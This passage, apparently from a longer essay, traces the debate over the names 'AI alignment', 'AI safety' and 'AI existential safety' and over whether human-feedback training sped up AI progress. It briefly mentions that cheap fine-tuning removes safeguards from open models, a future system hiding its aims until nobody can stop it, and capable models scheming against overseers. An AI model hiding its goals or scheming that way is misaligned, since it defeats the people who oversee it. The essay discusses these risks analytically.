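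OpenAI's GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, had learned only to continue text from the internet. Krueger recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that a user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a list of fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank, instead of simply asking. Krueger writes that GPT-3 could already do basically the same things as ChatGPT, but that alignment techniques made it into a product anybody could use. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

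That is close to what Critch predicted, but it also fits Christiano's account of how companies behave. Earlier chatbots were often offensive and ChatGPT was much more polite, so the research improved the product as well as helping to sell it.

Christiano, who had worked on human-feedback training at OpenAI, defended it in 2023. He thought that training on well-chosen example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT owed much of its success to a free and convenient chat window. He argued that somebody would have developed human-feedback training anyway once it became commercially important, and that developing it early let researchers start on harder problems, such as training AI for work that people can't easily judge. He guessed that his work on the method and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

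One critic replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and drawn about $10 billion of additional investment into AI. The critic attributed most of this to human-feedback training and estimated the acceleration at eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano thought that withholding ChatGPT altogether would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. These are all guesses that depend on how soon another company would have released something similar.

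Losing a few weeks may not even be harmful. Christiano argued that if useful AI were held back, people would underestimate it for longer and then catch up more abruptly. By 2024 Critch also accepted that faster progress can sometimes be safer, because a late breakthrough could use a larger stock of computing power all at once. Krueger is unconvinced, and in *Sociotechnical AI safety* he predicts a much bigger jump when organisations stop waiting for humans to discuss each result, so that decisions take milliseconds instead of weeks.

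### Telling safety from capability

Reliability and capability are hard to separate in practice, although the invented example treats them as separate quantities. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of standard AI safety tests, compared dozens of models' safety scores with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. The paper recommends that machine-learning researchers reserve the name "AI safety" for goals they can separate empirically from general gains in capability.

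This gives some support to Critch's low marks. If a kind of reliability improves whenever companies build stronger models, it will improve without help from people worried about extinction. But the improvement can still be real, since a model that understands more may well make fewer dangerous mistakes. The correlation also doesn't show what persuaded a company to launch. It mainly makes Christiano's model harder to test, because a rise in reliability from 75 to 80 might actually be a rise in capability.

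### Nielsen's stronger claim

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute went further than Critch. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argued that much alignment work makes catastrophe more likely. He uses ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean AI that can outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and also act in the physical world. He thinks the basic danger is the power such AI would provide, whether or not humans keep control of it. The understanding of nature needed to find new medicines may also reveal cheap ways to kill most of humanity.

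Companies can train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects armed forces and some open-source developers to want systems with fewer restrictions. Safeguards are also easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

Nielsen calls alignment "a form of market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers, governments and the press want well-behaved products. They have much less reason to pay for stopping the spread of dangerous technology, and alignment work means this will be needed sooner. He makes the same criticism of interpretability, although Critch gave it an eight. He judges work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. He fears that many alignment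 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Nielsen's main example is human-feedback training, so the uncertainty about ChatGPT also applies to his case. He accepts that alignment work reduces the danger of losing control of AI, at least in the short term. Whether the work does more harm than good then depends on how far it brings deployment forward, and he gives no figure. If Christiano's estimate of a few days is about right, even a small reduction in the danger could outweigh the lost time. If deployment comes several years sooner, Nielsen's conclusion is much more plausible.

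### Is there a fixed standard?

Recent launches don't fit well with the idea of one fixed standard. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, that was openly hostile to some users, although ChatGPT had already shown that a company could do better. Krueger notes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that AI systems have never been perfectly aligned and still misbehave, and that nobody knows how much alignment is enough.

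Companies now release a series of models and correct faults as they go. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, said in Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* that this approach lets developers improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. That is reassuring if mistakes stay small enough to learn from, and some researchers are reassured. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. But Leike also said that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because their models weren't yet really superhuman.

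The level of reliability customers require probably varies with the use. A hospital should expect more of an AI system than someone who wants help with a birthday poem should. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that people will spend more on safety as they give AI more critical work, though markets may adapt too slowly. Within a single critical use, Critch may be largely right that customers wait for a certain level of reliability and that research helps companies reach it sooner. Across the whole market, though, companies clearly trade reliability against other things, as Christiano said.

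But customers choose these standards to protect themselves, and no customer would bear more than a tiny part of the harm from human extinction. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, made a similar argument in late 2025, according to Transformer. He thought safe, aligned AI was possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. He didn't expect them to do this without regulation.

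## Is it a better name, and who uses it?

Critch expected "alignment" to keep its narrow meaning because he thought AI researchers had already settled on it. Some of his colleagues remember the word having a much broader meaning. If they are right, he was asking them to give up the name of their whole field, and "AI existential safety" has to be good enough to justify the trouble of switching.

### What "alignment" first meant

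The oldest use of "alignment" that Critch found is plainly narrow. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, studied a person who delegates a task to an artificial agent with different values and a different view of the problem. They identified conditions under which the person could trust the agent, and proved that it is always possible to create those conditions. Critch acknowledged that, as far as he knew, fear of extinction played no part in this work, and that later researchers who did fear extinction never cited it. The paper shows that the narrow meaning comes naturally to computer scientists, but it does not show that anyone took that meaning from it.

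Soares and Fallenstein brought the word "alignment" into the debate about extinction with their 2014 agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They called a smarter-than-human system aligned with human interests if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Both sides can claim this definition because it concerns the goals of a single machine, as the narrow sense does, but requires those goals to benefit people in general and not just the machine's owner.

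Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded MIRI under another name, went much further in *AI alignment* (2015), an entry for the website Arbital. He defined the subject as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and even included debates about how quickly an AI might gain in ability. The entry dates from March 2015, but he updated it in January 2017, so the wording may be later than 2015. The LessWrong wiki's entry, *AI alignment*, by Yudkowsky and colleagues, still opened with this definition in February 2025.

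By 2017 people were also using "alignment" narrowly. In a talk at Google, Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, spoke of aligning AI with its "operators' goals". *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, reports that AI researchers, when pressed, typically said a value-aligned AI would follow "the user's values", although Stuart Russell had spoken of the human race's values. Christiano made the narrow sense explicit in the 2018 post that Critch cited, defining an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operator wants.

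In 2023, people argued about this history in the comments on a forum post by Krueger. One commenter wanted the field to return to the broad sense of "alignment", arguing that Yudkowsky's definition came first and that Christiano had once used "AI alignment" for building systems that "robustly advance human interests". In the commenter's view, Christiano then caused the confusion, probably unintentionally, by applying the established name to a narrower idea. Since that idea was now called "intent alignment", the field could use "alignment" in the broad sense again, and people could say "AI x-safety" wherever the risk of confusion was too great.

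Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky's definition predated his own usage but thought it an extremely bad one. Most people working on AI believe they are helping it produce good outcomes, so nearly all of them could claim to work on alignment. The definition would include AI ethics, efforts to share the benefits of AI more fairly, and any gain in ability that turned out well. It would even cover making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't start a war by accident. He argued that anyone who used the word so broadly had no right to complain when other people stretched it too.

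The broad definition of "alignment" seems to be older than Christiano's, at least among people worried about extinction, and Critch left it out of his list of precedents. But MIRI's own staff used the word in both senses, so it never had a settled meaning for Christiano to overturn.

Krueger's post also raises a problem for Critch's definition of alignment. Krueger distinguished three uses of "AI alignment": getting AI systems to do what people want, getting them to try to do it, and a new brand name for the community that wants to prevent extinction. He wanted to keep only the second. The brand name suggests that giving AI systems the right intentions is the only way to keep humanity alive, when international coordination or better methods of checking AI might also help. The first use is too broad, because people can reply that most AI research is about getting AI systems to do what people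 want. Critch's definition covers succeeding as well as trying, so the same reply applies to it, as does much of Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky.

### Objections to "existential safety"

People who find the old terms confusing may still dislike the new one. Christiano expected "AI existential safety" to be clearer than "AI safety" and to last longer, but he regretted that "AI existential safety forum" was "a bit of a mouthful".

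Readers of an introductory series by the researcher Richard Ngo had a similar discussion in 2020. The series was about the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. One reader suggested replacing "AI safety" in its title with a phrase such as "AI existential safety" or "extinction risk". Others relayed the complaint that no field has a three-word name, or worried that "extinction" would make the series look odd, since even specialists seldom used the word. The phrase "AGI safety" went into the title instead. One argument for it was that AGI would be so powerful that people would naturally take "safety" to mean existential safety.

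Long names also tend to get shortened. One commenter in 2023 complained that people easily reduce "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which also covers the safety of self-driving cars. "X-safety" is shorter, but newcomers have to learn what the x stands for. Critch suggests saying "large scale risk" to audiences who don't know the term. That is sensible, but the people most likely to misunderstand "AI safety" may then never hear the name he invented to replace it.

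"Existential" is ambiguous too, since Critch's November definition, unlike the one in ARCHES, also covers some futures that people survive. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, he had already proposed solving this on the podcast by calling these other outcomes "societal-scale risks". People could then work on preventing them without first agreeing on whether they are worse than extinction.

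In 2022, Soares explained why he preferred to say that he worked on alignment rather than safety. He thought "safety" suggests to many people that a harmless but useless AI would count as success, or that nobody should ever take a risk. His own standard for a safe AGI was no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He reasoned that anyone who could make a really useful system that safe would find it fairly easy to make it much safer. He wanted AI to bring about the best possible long-term future, and survival was only part of that.

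Adding "existential" wouldn't satisfy Soares. A world that never built powerful AI might be existentially safe, at least from AI, but he thinks it is critically important that humanity eventually builds superintelligence. But Critch has a good answer. He describes existential safety as a cause that people can support without subscribing to effective altruism, longtermism or any other niche philosophy. People who disagree about the best possible future can still agree that they don't want everyone to die, and it is useful to have a name for that shared goal.

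The rival names aren't obviously better. "Catastrophic risk" is easier to understand, but one participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that it could also describe accidents that kill dozens, and thought "existential risk" was a safer choice. Another half-jokingly suggested a forum for "AIdontkilleveryoneism", a variant of the in-joke "AI notkilleveryoneism". People wouldn't confuse that with self-driving cars, but it is probably too informal for a university to use in a professor's title.

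### Where the name has caught on

Critch said in an undated forum comment that he had been pushing the terms "AI x-risk" and "AI x-safety" for about five years. Krueger also calls his field "AI x-safety", and wrote in 2026 that people had popularised "AI existential safety" to stop "AI safety" from becoming too diluted.

The Future of Life Institute is the most visible user of the phrase. In September 2021, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch had worked on ARCHES, published *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021), which invited applications for the Institute's new fellowships in "AI existential safety". The Institute also lists professors under the heading *AI Existential Safety Community*. Its page on *Technical PhD Fellowships* names seventeen award winners, including Stephen Casper, who later argued that AI companies concentrate too much on alignment. A fellowship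 pays tuition and fees for five years, plus $40,000 a year to students in the United States, Britain and Canada.

The fellowship rules make the distinction Critch wanted, using his favourite example. Keeping self-driving cars from colliding doesn't count as existential safety research unless it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. However, the Institute defines an existential catastrophe almost in Bostrom's words rather than Critch's. The fellowships may not last. The Institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and gave no date for reopening it.

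The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine AI companies in six categories, including "Existential Safety", "Current Harms" and "Governance & Accountability". This closely matches Critch's scheme, in which existential safety is one part of the general subject of safety. The companies did worst in existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. Journalists don't always distinguish existential safety from safety in general. In December 2025, the headline of a Fortune article about the previous edition, Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), called the whole index "an existential safety index".

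*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a chapter published by Open Book Publishers, also uses the phrase. It traces the history of "AI existential safety" from Alan Turing to recent work on language models, defines the term in Critch's words, and cites his post.

These examples don't amount to a general change of vocabulary, and several come from circles in which Critch and Krueger were already well known. Krueger, for instance, sits on the seven-member panel that grades the companies for the Institute. The older names are also still in use. The Alignment Forum has kept its name, and Leike's group at Anthropic does "alignment" research. Even the Institute's reviewers, when they criticised the French company Mistral for neglecting existential safety, complained that its leaders had set out no "control or alignment strategy". Krueger also recalls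 that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

### Using the name without the argument

Using the term "AI existential safety" can commit a writer to little of Critch's argument, as a chapter by Burden and colleagues shows. They took their definition of existential safety from Critch's November post, but they took their definition of alignment from ARCHES, where an aligned system may serve humanity as a whole. They then describe much of the field's history as an effort to understand alignment. A reader could finish the chapter without learning that Critch thought alignment research did little for survival.

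Other researchers have accepted much of Critch's argument without adopting the term. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) argues that even aligned systems don't necessarily make society safe, because so much depends on how AI systems, people and institutions affect one another. This is close to Critch's view, but the paper calls the goal "AI safety". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction from safety engineering, which aims to prevent deadly failures in systems such as aircraft and power stations. It argues that AI developers neglect safety when they treat a system as safe because it does what they intended.

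The Future of Life Institute has taken up the name and part of the argument. It offers fellowships for research on making sure that AI systems have no incentive to deceive their overseers. This is alignment work by most definitions, so the Institute evidently thinks such research can help humanity survive. But it is wary of who benefits from it. Fellows must acknowledge the Institute's view that joining a company that is racing to build AGI without pushing for strong regulation is bad for humanity, even if they work on its safety team. Fellows who join such a company within two years of finishing must give half of their pay to charity, which is stricter than anything Critch asked for.

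### How Critch's forecasts turned out

Critch favoured names that he thought would keep their meanings. His boldest forecast was that "alignment", in the narrow sense, was relatively unlikely to drift as it became more popular. But Krueger describes a good deal of drift in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. He says the word originally meant the hard technical problem of making an AI system that people could safely trust with important decisions. After GPT-3, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots, AI researchers began to use it for "getting LLMs to do what we want". Krueger objects that alignment is only about what a system wants, and that a system can also fail because it doesn't know how to do the task.

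This is a change from Krueger's meaning but hardly from Critch's, which always included success. Common usage has moved towards Critch's definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this, finding that much current research takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". But it also says that the literature contains many definitions, some incompatible.

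Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sorted many of these definitions into three groups.

| Meaning | An aligned AI system... | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | does what its users or developers want | A model describes a picture wrongly |
| Social judiciousness | doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society | A recommendation system polarises its audience |
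| Takeover avoidance | doesn't pursue undesirable goals in the real world | A future system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

Making AI reliable, reducing misinformation and preventing takeover can conflict. Training a chatbot to make fewer false statements improves its reliability and may reduce misinformation, but someone worried about takeover might object because a more competent system could be better at scheming against the people who oversee it. Critch was right that the narrow meaning of "alignment" would thrive, but wrong if he expected it to be the only one. Kulveit and colleagues also used the word more broadly, applying it to whole societies.

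He was more accurate in predicting that "alignment" would not last as a synonym for existential safety. In 2021 Krueger wrote in his doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential safety. About five years later, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". That is only one conversation, but Soares had also noticed the change. In 2022, while defending "alignment", he said that the word's meaning was drifting and that he might soon need a new word.

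Critch's forecast about "safety" has fared worse. He thought that using "AI safety" to mean existential safety would have very little staying power as safety research grew. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that researchers still often define the field as wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Some sources combine this definition with a broader one. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for instance, describes the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Krueger wrote in 2026 that "AI safety" was again shorthand for "AI x-safety", while also covering a larger set of concerns. He also reported that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry had associated "AI safety" with "wokeness", and that some organisations had switched to "AI security",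 a complication Critch hadn't foreseen.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini agree with Critch that "AI safety" ought to cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy. But they oppose any sharp disciplinary boundary between existential risks and lesser ones, because such boundaries affect whose work researchers read and which experts governments consult. A separate field of "existential safety" could easily create such a boundary. Critch didn't use the term to exclude people, though, and he rated fairness research as far more helpful to existential safety than preference learning.
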